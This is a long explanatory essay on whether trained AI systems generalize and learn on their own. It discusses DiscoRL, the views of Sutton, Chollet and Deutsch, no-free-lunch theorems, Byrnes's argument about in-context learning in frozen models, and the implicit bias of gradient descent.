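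The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it unchanged on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in its discovery. They then added those collections to the discovery set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL performed well in environments whose observations and actions were radically different from those used for discovery, and that the rule improved when they added more, and more varied, environments to the discovery set. Gaspard (2026) writes in *GREMLIN* that an earlier learned rule, Learned Policy Gradient, had already transferred from simple tasks such as grid worlds to Atari.

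Much of the objection to AlphaZero does not apply to DiscoRL. Its agents still start from scratch, so an agent learning Crafter has no training on Atari. But the rule that trains it depends on what happened in Atari. Different discovery games would have given the meta-network different weights, and so changed the course of training in Crafter. AlphaZero's update rule, by contrast, is the same formula whatever games it has been used on. The discovered rule generalizes by the textbook standard, because the researchers fitted it to one set of environments and it did well on others.

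Someone who thinks that only trained models generalize could also cite this result. The discovered rule is a network with fixed weights, fitted by gradient descent and tested on new cases, each of which is the training of another network. The rule is both a trained model and part of a training procedure, so choosing between the two is a false choice here. But this doesn't show that gradient descent itself generalizes. Gradient descent changes the weights of the agents and the meta-network, but it is a formula that people wrote, and it stayed the same throughout the 57 Atari games. The learned network, which sets the targets for gradient descent, is the part that carried over to new cases.

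It is less certain how far such a rule generalizes. The claims of success come from the people who built it, although they have released Disco103's code and weights so that others can check. The unseen environments were also all games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 on less similar tasks, in which an agent has to work with partners that are also adapting. Disco103 behaved differently from MAPPO, a hand-designed method for training several agents together. A 432-run search over learning rates and exploration settings changed Disco103's scores on two tasks by about 0.001 and 0.016, neither distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that the difference comes from the discovered rule and not from poor settings. If so, a learned rule keeps its tendencies on new tasks whether or not they are suitable, and those tendencies depend partly on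 which games its developers chose. Gaspard is studying whether the games need to be human-designed by training a rule on sixteen environments made from random neural networks, but he also selected those environments before training began.

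## The objection that training reaches only as far as its designer arranges

Some critics argue that the result of any training run reaches no further than people's choices of data, network, reward and training procedure allow. Even the update rules that DiscoRL learned depended on which games its developers chose.

The critics make different claims. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks good generalization comes from researchers, not from gradient descent. François Chollet thinks a high score can reflect what the developers put in, and he wants tests that correct for this. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that such programs create any knowledge of their own. An experiment that disproved one of these claims might have no bearing on the other two.

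### From Lovelace to Samuel

The objection dates back to at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied to several readings of this remark. One is that a machine can never do anything new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown out of what a teacher taught them. Another is that a machine can never surprise us. He answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations carelessly. He thought this second reading wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

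Turing also thought the objection might hold for some machines and fail for others. He compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it keeps growing. He suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned by adjusting how much weight it gave to features of a position, and it came to play better than he did. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and a redundant, incomplete list of features, without saying how much each one mattered. Yet a year later, in a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in *Science*, Samuel denied that machines had any originality. He wrote that any intentions a program seemed to have were either the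 programmer's own or followed from them by rules the programmer had laid down.

A program can be limited to its programmer's goals and still arrive at a solution that the programmer didn't know. Samuel chose the goal of winning at checkers, but he didn't know which weights would achieve it.

### Solving the problem and generalizing

In a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Richard Sutton whether reinforcement learning had ever shown as much transfer as a general agent would need. Sutton answered that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". He said that people try different things until they settle on a representation (the network's way of describing its situation) that happens to transfer well. There are very few automated techniques for promoting transfer, he said, and modern deep learning uses none of them. When a model does generalize well, in his view, "the researchers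 did it", because gradient descent "will not make you generalize well" and will only make the model solve the problem it was given.

Sutton uses "generalization" for any influence, good or bad, that training in one situation has on behaviour in others. His main evidence that deep learning generalizes badly is catastrophic interference, where training a network on something new damages what it had already learned. The cubic from the opening example, which gave about −37 at 10, shows a mild case. Training it further on the single point (10, 20), with a small enough step size, raises the output at 10 to 20. Because the same four weights determine the output for every input, this also moves the output at 3 from 6 to about 7.6 and the output at 2 from 4 to about 4.5.

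Patel objected that language models had progressed from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what information these models have already seen, so they are a poor basis for science. He added that if only one method gets all the problems right, finding it isn't generalization, which requires a choice between good and bad ways to handle new problems. His use of the word is narrower than the textbook one and would exclude the straight line through three points, because w = 2 is the only value that fits.

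Patel then brought up programming, where many designs meet the same specification and models were getting better at choosing the ones developers like. Sutton answered that "there's nothing in the algorithms that will cause them to generalize well" and that people fiddle with a system until it generalizes well.

Gradient descent was biased toward small weights in the cubic example, so Sutton's "nothing" is too strong if it means that the algorithm favours no solution over another. But that bias gave a poor answer at 10, so the example supports a weaker version of his claim, that gradient descent is biased toward some solutions but not necessarily the ones we want. Sutton gives less support for crediting the researchers. He said that there was "no other explanation", but did not describe an experiment that separates their contribution from the algorithm's.

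### Why the training data can't decide alone

The situation Sutton describes, where several solutions fit and something has to choose between them, can be stated precisely in mathematical terms. A rule that answers yes or no for every string of three bits has eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the training data give yes for 011 and 101, and no for 000, 001, 010 and 100, then four of the 256 rules agree with all six answers, one for each way of filling in 110 and 111. The last three columns of the table show how many of the two unseen answers a predictor gets right under each rule.

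| Rule that fits the six examples | 110 | 111 | Predicts yes, yes | Predicts no, no | Predicts no, yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least two bits are 1 | yes | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The last bit is 1, and so is at least one other | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exactly two bits are 1 | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The last bit is 1, and so is exactly one other | no | no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

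If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, the remaining four are equally likely too. Every predictor, whether a neural network, a lookup table or a person, then averages one right answer out of two, the same as tossing a coin. David Wolpert proved the general result, a no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight, any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set.

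Tom Mitchell had reached the practical conclusion in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He considered a learner with no inductive bias, which means it has only the training examples to choose between rules. It keeps every rule that fits them and classifies new inputs by majority vote. For the input 110, two of the four rules output yes and two output no. The same tie occurs for every unseen input, however many examples the learner has had, so it can classify only inputs it has already seen.

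A bias can be a restriction or a preference. Choosing the form y = wx restricts the learner to straight lines. Gradient descent's tendency towards small weights is only a preference, because the cubic form still allows curves with larger weights.

This mathematics supports Sutton's view, because something other than the training examples has to break the tie. But nobody has to choose the tie-breaker deliberately, let alone know the answer. The person who fitted the cubic might have picked gradient descent for convenience, without knowing that it favours small weights.

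The theorem also applies to designers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the algorithms it covers include human intelligence. If all 256 rules were equally likely, an expert's hunch about 110 would be no more accurate than a coin toss. So the theorem gives no reason to credit the designer instead of the algorithm, since neither can generalize under its assumption.

### How much bias is enough

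The assumption that all rules are equally likely is strange, because most rules have no pattern, and the problems people care about are rarely like this. With 20-bit inputs, for example, there are about a million possible inputs, and the shortest way to write down most rules is roughly a list of a million answers.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real datasets have much lower complexity than datasets drawn uniformly at random, and that neural networks are also biased toward low complexity. They reported that networks designed for images could compress the labels of datasets from apparently unrelated domains. If so, a bias that designers chose for images can help with problems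 they weren't thinking about.

The bias doesn't have to be strong, either. Suppose that "at least two bits are 1" is the true rule 40% of the time and each of the other three is true 20% of the time. A learner that predicts yes for both unseen inputs now averages 1.2 right answers out of two, while one that predicts no for both averages 0.8. The first learner does better without knowing the rule because its bias favors the answer that is more often right.

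Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, developed the idea in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He recommends a soft bias, which lets the network represent a very wide range of functions but favors the simpler ones that fit the data.

The meaning of "simple" in this reply is unclear. It isn't obvious whether "exactly two bits are 1" is simpler than "at least two bits are 1", and Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to explanations based on simplicity applies here too. Designers therefore still affect the outcome, because the architecture they choose helps determine which functions count as simple for the network. But if one architecture works for many unrelated problems, designers don't have to arrange success task by task, and the objection that training reaches only as far as they arrange is much weaker.

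### New to the system, familiar to the developer

Chollet wants to distinguish a system's own ability from what its developers gave it. He writes that developers can "buy" skill at a task in two ways, by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. As an example of the second, he describes a nearest-neighbour table that lists situations and the right action for each. Given unlimited training data, the table could master any video game, because almost every situation would have a close match. But its ability to generalize would never improve, since that depends only on how it measures similarity.

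His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations the system itself hasn't encountered, which is what the textbook definition covers. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations neither the system nor its developer has encountered. On the second definition a hand-written program can generalize too, because the cases its author studied while writing it serve as its training data. This answers the puzzle of the hand-written chess engine better than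 either side did on Hacker News. The engine generalizes to the extent that it can handle positions unlike any its programmers had in mind.

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalize:

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases from a known distribution, given plenty of examples | A classifier that tells unseen pictures of cats from dogs |
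| Broad ("flexibility") | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators couldn't foresee, without further human help | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Humans |

In 2019 he placed deep learning at the local level and thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad one. His distinctions don't depend on that judgement, which was about the systems of the time.

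The same concern leads him to define a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilful is the more intelligent.

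Although some people cite Chollet against training, his formal scheme treats a procedure that creates and trains networks for games as an "intelligent system", and the network it produces for one game as only a "skill program". He allows that a learning procedure might generalize well, but denies that a high score on a task the developers knew about is enough to show it.

His criterion is hard to apply because testers would need to know what the developers had seen. It is even harder to apply to language models because, as Sutton complains, even their training data may be too large for anyone to check.

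### A robot that learns to walk

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) asks where the knowledge in a program's behaviour was created. He points out that a chatbot's joke may be evidence of thinking if the program composed it, but not if a programmer stored it there. He raises the same doubt about robots that learn to walk through simulated evolution.

In his example, a graduate student designs the robot's legs, motors and sensors and then breaks the problem of controlling them into parts. Turning by one angle is much like turning by another, so a single subroutine can handle all turns. After months, the student has what amounts to a language for giving instructions about walking. The student writes a simple program in it, such as "Walk forwards and stop if you hit an obstacle", and leaves the rest to an evolutionary algorithm. A computer simulates many randomly altered versions of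 the program, scores how well the robot walks with each one, keeps the best and alters it again. After thousands of rounds, the robot may walk quite well.

Deutsch agrees that this technique works, but he thinks the obvious explanation is the student's creativity, because the subroutines already contain general truths about geometry and mechanics. The student designed the whole language with walking in mind, and so is in no position to judge. Deutsch adds that these programs always seem to stop improving once they reach their intended aim, though he admits this isn't conclusive, since biological evolution gets stuck too.

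Deutsch proposes a test that leaves the student out. The experimenter takes a robot that already does some real job and happens to be able to walk, and replaces the program in its microprocessor with random numbers. The mutations are the kinds of errors that such processors make anyway, and the experimenter can run any number of simulations. Deutsch says he is mistaken if the robot ever walks better than it did originally, and "very much mistaken" if it keeps improving after that.

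A robot that passed would be strong evidence against him, but we wouldn't learn much from a failure. Most random strings of machine instructions do nothing useful, so selection might never find a slightly better walker to keep. Evolution could fail this test and still create knowledge under easier conditions. The test also still depends on people, because somebody has to write the simulation. *Evolutionary Robotics and SAGA* observes that a simulator is "limited by the knowledge of the programmer" about which factors matter.

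Deutsch was writing about evolutionary algorithms, and his argument relies heavily on the subroutines. A neural network can learn to control a robot without them. Researchers in evolutionary robotics have started with random genes that set the connection strengths of a small network, which turns sensor readings into motor commands. They then selected for moving fast and straight. Gradient descent also commonly starts from random weights. In these cases an objector has to find the designer's knowledge in the architecture, the scoring or the simulated physics. All of these contain knowledge, but none of it needs to describe how to walk.

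People often credit the programmer anyway. A 2003 Discover magazine article described a simulated figure that learned to march across a screen without an animator's help, and attributed the intelligence to "some clever programming".

The natural reply is that a designer can arrange the conditions for a discovery without making it. If a university builds an observatory and an astronomer there finds a comet, the astronomer made the discovery. Samuel arranged for his checkers program to learn how much each feature of a position mattered. He could have typed in the numbers himself if he had already known them.

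Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels also counts against crediting generalization to the designer alone, since the networks stopped generalizing when only the labels changed. Objectors can count the people who took, chose and labelled the pictures as designers too, but they are then claiming only that networks learn from what people give them, which few would dispute.

Another common reply is that trained systems surprise the people who built them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers. In one, a researcher selected simulated creatures for speed over the ground, expecting them to evolve ways of moving, and got tall creatures that fell over. But surprise alone doesn't show that anything new came from outside the design. A program that prints the digits of pi can also surprise its author, even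 though every digit follows from the program. The falling creatures even partly support the objection, because the scoring rule rewarded falling over, and a better search would only have found better ways to fall.

A better argument is that training can produce rules its designers could not have written down. *Evolutionary Computing*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, has a section titled "The Computer Can Know More than the Programmer". This is true of the image networks in a practical sense, since nobody who built them could have written out the rule they use to recognize a cat. Unlike the digits of pi, that rule depends on 50,000 pictures as well as on the program.

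### Evolution as a designer

If whoever supplies the bias gets the credit for generalizing, people don't get credit for their own learning. Chollet considers it plausible that evolution gave humans innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and he calls such priors the source of our ability to generalize. By the objector's standard, evolution should get the credit when a child learns to play the piano.

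Chollet can accept most of this. His measure controls for innate human knowledge just as it controls for what engineers build into a machine. He also treats evolution as the developer of humans and finds that humans still pass, because they handle situations that no human encountered while the species evolved. His examples include playing the piano and doing linear algebra.

Deutsch draws the line at creative thought, which produces knowledge that wasn't there before. When exercise strengthens a muscle, he argues, the genes already contained the knowledge of how to respond, and a chatbot's tricks are similar. *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge*, an episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything about the walking robot, discusses the "two sources hypothesis", according to which natural selection and human minds are the only known sources of knowledge. This gives Deutsch a reason to credit the child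 and not the robot. But he also says that anyone who can't program a mental ability hasn't understood it. Since he doesn't claim to know how to program creative thought, by his own rule he can't yet say exactly what the robot lacks.

The comparison is a bigger problem for Sutton. Natural selection keeps whatever reproduces under present conditions, so it too solves only present problems, yet it produced animals that generalize well. Sutton can accept that an automatic process could do this, since he wants "algorithms that will cause the generalization to be good". The fiddling he attributes to researchers is also a kind of procedure, in which they try a change, check it on new cases and keep it if it helps. DiscoRL already automates part of that procedure for update rules.

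But unlike evolution, which couldn't prepare anyone for a piano exam, researchers usually know which benchmark they will face and can keep changing the network until its score goes up.

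## The dispute over whether a frozen model still learns

Researchers can change a network until its score improves, but they usually freeze it before anyone else uses it. People disagree about whether a frozen network can still learn, and most of the argument concerns in-context learning in large language models.

In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. The definition doesn't mention weights. Suppose a company sorts its customers' emails into five categories with private names such as "Harbour" and "Lantern". A frozen model that wasn't trained on these names sorts 20 of 100 emails correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Somebody then pastes twenty labelled emails into its input, and it sorts 85 of the next 100 correctly. In Mitchell's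 terms, the task is sorting emails, the measure is the share sorted correctly, and the experience is the twenty labelled emails.

The model's answer is a function f(w, c, x) of the weights w, the input so far c and the new email x. The labelled emails changed c but not w. If "the program" means the weights and the fixed procedure for applying them, it hasn't improved, because neither changed. It has improved if "the program" also includes the input so far. People sometimes include even more.

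| What counts as "the program" | What the twenty emails change | Does it learn, by Mitchell's definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Nothing | No |
| The weights and the current input | The input | Yes, until the conversation ends |
| The weights, the input and a file of saved notes | The input and the file | Yes, for as long as the file exists and the model consults it |
| The product over several versions | Perhaps the next version's weights | Yes, if the developers train on the emails and the next version sorts better |

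What people count as learning often depends on why they need the definition. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, counts only changes to the weights when it states that "deployed models do not learn from user interaction". The paper focuses on government institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities. They need a fixed model to test, and their results stay valid until the developer releases an update.

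Drawing the boundary at the weights is awkward for anyone who also thinks that training is learning, even though it seems natural. The training loop in the straight-line example was also fixed code, and only the stored number w changed. We say that the system learned because we count w as part of it. Someone who thinks that frozen models learn can ask why c shouldn't count too.

One answer is that Mitchell's definition is then too broad. An address book gets better at supplying phone numbers with every entry, but few people would say it learns. So most of the dispute is about what else the definition should require. People who say that a frozen model doesn't learn may mean that it picks up nothing from its input, that it loses whatever it picks up, or that what it picks up is shallow. These claims are easy to confuse, and an argument for one can count against another.

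### Whether the model picks up anything

Chollet made the boldest of these claims in June 2024, about the models of that time. In Patel's *Francois Chollet*, a podcast interview, he called most use of a language model "static inference". He said that the user prompts a frozen model and gets an answer, and that the model learns nothing while answering because "its state is not adapting to the task at hand".

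The remark about the model's state is wrong if taken literally. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the activations for a new email are different when the twenty labelled emails come first.

Chollet's remark makes more sense given his view that a language model stores a vast number of small programs from its training and fetches whichever one fits the prompt. Patel objected that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after getting a dictionary and a grammar book in its input. Chollet answered that the model was presumably reusing a suitable template from its training data. But a template for translating from a dictionary doesn't contain this language's words, so the model must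 have taken those from its input. Chollet's answer therefore supports the claim that what the model picked up was shallow, but it also implies that the model picked up something.

Chollet's later remarks confirm that he did not see frozen weights as the obstacle. In December 2024, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he still held that a model which can only "memorize, fetch, apply" cannot pick up new skills as it goes. He made an exception for OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes his explanation that o3 overcomes the problem by generating and executing its own programs, which take the form of that written reasoning. Chollet listed test-time training, which does change the weights, as another way to do this. In The Decoder's later *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he grouped both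 under "test-time adaptation", in which a model modifies its own state to suit an unfamiliar task.

Sutton judges whether a model is learning by whether its weights change. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed gave a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton said that "all learning is continual" and that the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because nobody thought of learning as a special phase that ends. When the host pointed out that chatbots remember things about her and learn from context, he replied that their weights never change. He said that creating a language model involved forming and organizing a great many new concepts, all in the weights, and he wants that process to continue.

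In Javed's view, a frozen model has stopped learning. New context changes its state, but the model learned during training how to use a changed state to make its next prediction. This is a consistent way to use the word "learning", though it doesn't rule out also calling it learning when the model uses new examples. The model acquired its ability to use examples earlier, but children are also born with an ability to learn, and we still say that they learn things afterwards.

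### Whether it lasts

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the frozen model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, because everything the model learns in context vanishes when the conversation ends. But to lose something it learned, the model must have learned it first, just as someone who looks up a phone number, dials it and then forgets it did know the number for a minute.

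How long the learning lasts also depends on whether people save and reuse the text. If the company saves the twenty labelled emails and puts them at the start of every conversation, f(w, c, x) has the same w and c as before, and the model sorts as well as it did the first time. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and in standard designs the computation needed to process the text grows faster than its length. Someone or something also has to organize the saved text. "Continual learning" usually means that a system keeps acquiring knowledge or skill during use, retains it, and builds on it, which requires more than storage.

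Sutton and Javed think this requires changing the weights, although Javed allows that some knowledge can stay in the context. His example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because walking had always relied on that sense. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain can revise something that had been true for twenty years, and Javed wants machines to be able to do the same.

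Their general reason is what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Every agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations. It does best with ones that suit the part of the world it is currently in, so it has to adjust them when it moves to another part. This is a good argument for wanting systems that keep learning, but it doesn't show that the adjustments must be in the weights, which is the point in dispute.

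Some companies already update their models' weights after release. Cursor, a coding tool, updates its autocomplete model on data pooled from many users. Javed counts this as continual learning but thinks it is inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Updating a network on one person's examples tends to cause the catastrophic interference that Sutton complained of to Patel. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives, and would keep adding new units with random weights as candidates for gradient descent to use. He and Javed have a stake in the answer because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents along these lines.

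### Byrnes's argument that it stays shallow

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model with fixed weights can't do what he calls "real" continual learning, however long its input is. He bases his standard on systems that do learn, such as the human brain over a lifetime, AlphaZero, and a 2013 deep Q network that learned to play Atari games. These systems acquire knowledge, by which he means new ways of understanding the world, as well as information about what is happening in it. They have enough capacity to get from random weights to expert skill, and they build on what they have learned to learn more. They can also work out things that nobody shows them, as AlphaZero did when it became strong at chess without human games to copy.

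The email sorter falls well short, because it had labelled examples to copy and picked up only how one company uses five words. Byrnes thinks that longer inputs and better note-taking help only with keeping track of this kind of information. He argues that no set of notes would replace the twenty years a 15-year-old needs to become an expert.

Byrnes's main argument concerns networks that learn by imitation, as language models do when they learn to predict text. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trains on a record of the moves the Atari program made while improving from random play over a million rounds. If the transformer is then frozen and left to play, it may match the play in the record. But Byrnes denies that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it far surpassed anything in the record, even if all those moves fitted into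 its input.

Byrnes says an ideal imitator could search through every computable procedure, identify the Atari program's learning rule and run it. A transformer, however, can only settle on a procedure that it can compute with fixed weights. Byrnes doesn't believe any such computation could replace millions of weight updates, each starting from the result of the last. He thinks the only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to carry them out.

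The straight line is an exception. Gradient descent approaches w = 2 step by step, but a formula gives the answer directly by multiplying each x by its y, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared x values. For the three points, this gives 28/14 = 2. A program that applies the formula to any points in its input gets what endless training would give, without updating any weights. Byrnes's argument holds only if large-scale learning has no comparable shortcut. That is plausible for reproducing a trained model exactly, since nobody knows a formula for the result of AlphaZero's 700,000 training steps. It is less obvious for a model that only has to end up with similar abilities.

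Byrnes illustrates the argument with a thought experiment. Someone trains a language model on data from which linear algebra and everything that derives from it have been removed, then puts a linear algebra textbook in the model's input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the book doesn't answer directly, or develop the subject further. He points out that nobody has tried this.

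His reason has to do with how these models compute. A language model is a stack of layers, and it produces each token in a forward pass, which runs through the layers in order. A layer can use what lower layers computed from the earlier text, but not what higher layers computed. At the 72nd token, for example, layer 4 can't use what layer 7 computed at the 12th. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of a pass, which is the number of steps that can build on one another within it.

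Some subjects have to be understood in order. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A typical sentence in a linear algebra textbook relates one unfamiliar concept to another. If none of these concepts are in a model's weights, the model has to build them all up within a single pass before it can write a useful token. The weights are the same on the next pass, so the book is as unintelligible as before. A student who opens the same book is equally lost at first, but her brain changes as she reads, and after a few weeks the sentences begin to make sense. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would be of little use because they would just be another textbook.

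As evidence, Byrnes points to the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data, and to reports that models do worst in unusual private codebases full of connections that appear nowhere on the internet. Both observations fit his view, but they also fit the milder view that models can learn from context, just not as well as they learn from training data.

He grants that a frozen model may be able to imitate a few steps of weight updating, and perhaps what human geniuses could work out in a minute. He also warns against inferring that language models are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence.

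### The replies

The most developed reply was that stored activations can do what Byrnes thinks only updated weights can do. To avoid repeating work, a language model keeps some of its activations for earlier tokens in the KV cache and uses them on every later pass. For the pass that produces the next token, a number in this cache differs little from a number in the weights, since both exist before the pass begins and both affect its result. A model could work out what a matrix is and write itself an explanation, and the activations stored for that explanation would then represent the concept in later passes. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes a related possibility, in which a specially learned KV cache would hold knowledge that is hard to put into words.

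Byrnes answered that the lowest layers still have to start almost from scratch on each pass, because the stored entries for those layers contain hardly any processing of the context. The richer entries belong to high layers, and only high layers can read them.

His critic agreed about the single pass but pointed out that a model can get around the limit by writing. Each token comes out of the last layer and goes back in at the first, so the results of late layers do reach early ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to a million layers in sequence. But this route carries little information, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers.

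Byrnes replied that the model's written reasoning only adds more text to the textbook. The model must still make sense of this extended textbook in one pass, and he doesn't think any textbook could explain eigenvectors that quickly to a reader who knows no linear algebra.

This reply assumes that each pass has to grasp the subject as a whole. But people who do long division on paper don't hold the entire calculation in their heads. They look at the last line and write the next one. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate any computer in this way, by writing down intermediate results without understanding them, but he considers it an unrealistic way to do mathematics. So the two sides agree that fixed weights and enough room for intermediate results would be sufficient in principle. They disagree about whether any feasible training would produce a model that uses that room well. The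 critic thought that reinforcement learning might, by teaching a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several of them, and notice when it hasn't understood. He conceded that current models were bad at this and that such training would be inefficient, but thought that human progress in linear algebra had also been messy and inefficient.

Another participant, who found Byrnes's argument convincing, asked what would happen if the first layer could look back at the last layer's activations from the previous token. A sceptic could still say that the new concepts are foreign to the weights of such a model, but the weights would only need to contain a rule for learning, and the activations would come to contain the understanding of linear algebra. Gradient descent works the same way, with fixed code updating the weights. Byrnes accepts that a network with a billion-number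 memory could in principle imitate the training of another network with a billion weights, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to train it to do so, or to run it at a tolerable cost.

Other critics thought Byrnes was asking for too much. One described an assistant that records a user's favourite colour in a database and can answer questions about it from then on. The critic argued that a system keeps learning if it keeps acquiring knowledge and using it, whatever the mechanism. This is right by Mitchell's definition. Byrnes said people could call it whatever they liked, but it wasn't what he meant by learning. He imagined giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man would look up a fact about pulsed lasers and not know what a laser was. The critic objected that language models, unlike this man, already understand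 most of what is in the books. Byrnes agreed, but said the models would be in the man's position with a science that nobody has invented yet.

The line between information and knowledge is harder to draw in ordinary work. Another critic noted that models can do programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours, part of which the expert spends learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes denied that the model learns anything during such tasks. He said that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them by recombining things they already knew. But that reader would still have to find out how the particular codebase fits together, and would work better afterward. Byrnes can call this information, but it includes how the parts relate to one another, and he counted relations of that kind as understanding in the case of linear algebra.

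Byrnes has no objection to language models as parts of a system that learns. One commenter proposed repeatedly letting a model work something out in its context and then training it on the result. Byrnes doubts that this closed loop would yield useful new concepts, but he would count it as a real continual learning algorithm because the model's weights keep changing. He would credit the learning to the code that assembles the data and runs gradient descent. AlphaZero, one of his own examples of a real learner, also depends on code that turns its games into weight updates, and without that code its network would be as frozen as a chatbot's.

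## Does gradient descent add anything to the designer's choices?

Sutton told Patel that gradient descent only solves the problem it is given, and that researchers deserve the credit when a model generalizes. Researchers can test this claim when many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. If gradient descent tends to find a setting that does well on new cases, and another procedure with the same data and network doesn't, then gradient descent has contributed to the generalization.

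### One example and two weights

The model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ perfectly fits a single training example with input (1, 1) and target 2 whenever its two weights add up to 2. The squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and its slope is the same for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Their sum moves towards 2 and the difference between them never changes.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
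| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |

In both runs, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started. The training example doesn't determine the output for (1, 0), so that output depends on gradient descent and on the starting point, which a person chose.

The person doesn't have to choose the starting weights precisely, though. If a computer picks both at random between −0.1 and 0.1, the output for (1, 0) after training is always between 0.9 and 1.1. If the range is −1 to 1, the output can be anything from 0 to 2. And if we skip gradient descent and draw pairs of weights between −3 and 3 until one fits, the output can be anything from −1 to 3. So gradient descent greatly narrows the range of outputs here, but only if the starting weights are small.

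Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias, because nobody wrote it into the error measure. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), many researchers believe that implicit bias is a key reason neural networks generalize. The example shows only that the bias exists. The right output for (1, 0) is 1 if both inputs matter equally, but if only the first input matters, the right output is 2 and both runs are wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no preference is good for every problem.

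### The widest margin

Mathematicians know which boundary gradient descent moves toward in one important case, where a straight boundary can separate two classes. Suppose a spam filter counts the exclamation marks in an email and learns a cutoff. Its training data is one legitimate email with 1 exclamation mark and two spam emails with 3 and 10. Any cutoff between 1 and 3 sorts them correctly.

The filter computes a score, wx + b, and calls an email spam if the score is positive. Let u be the score for a spam email and minus the score for any other email, so that u is positive when the filter is right. A common error measure is the sum of e^(−u) over the emails. This sum never reaches zero, so even after the filter gets every email right, gradient descent keeps making the weights larger.

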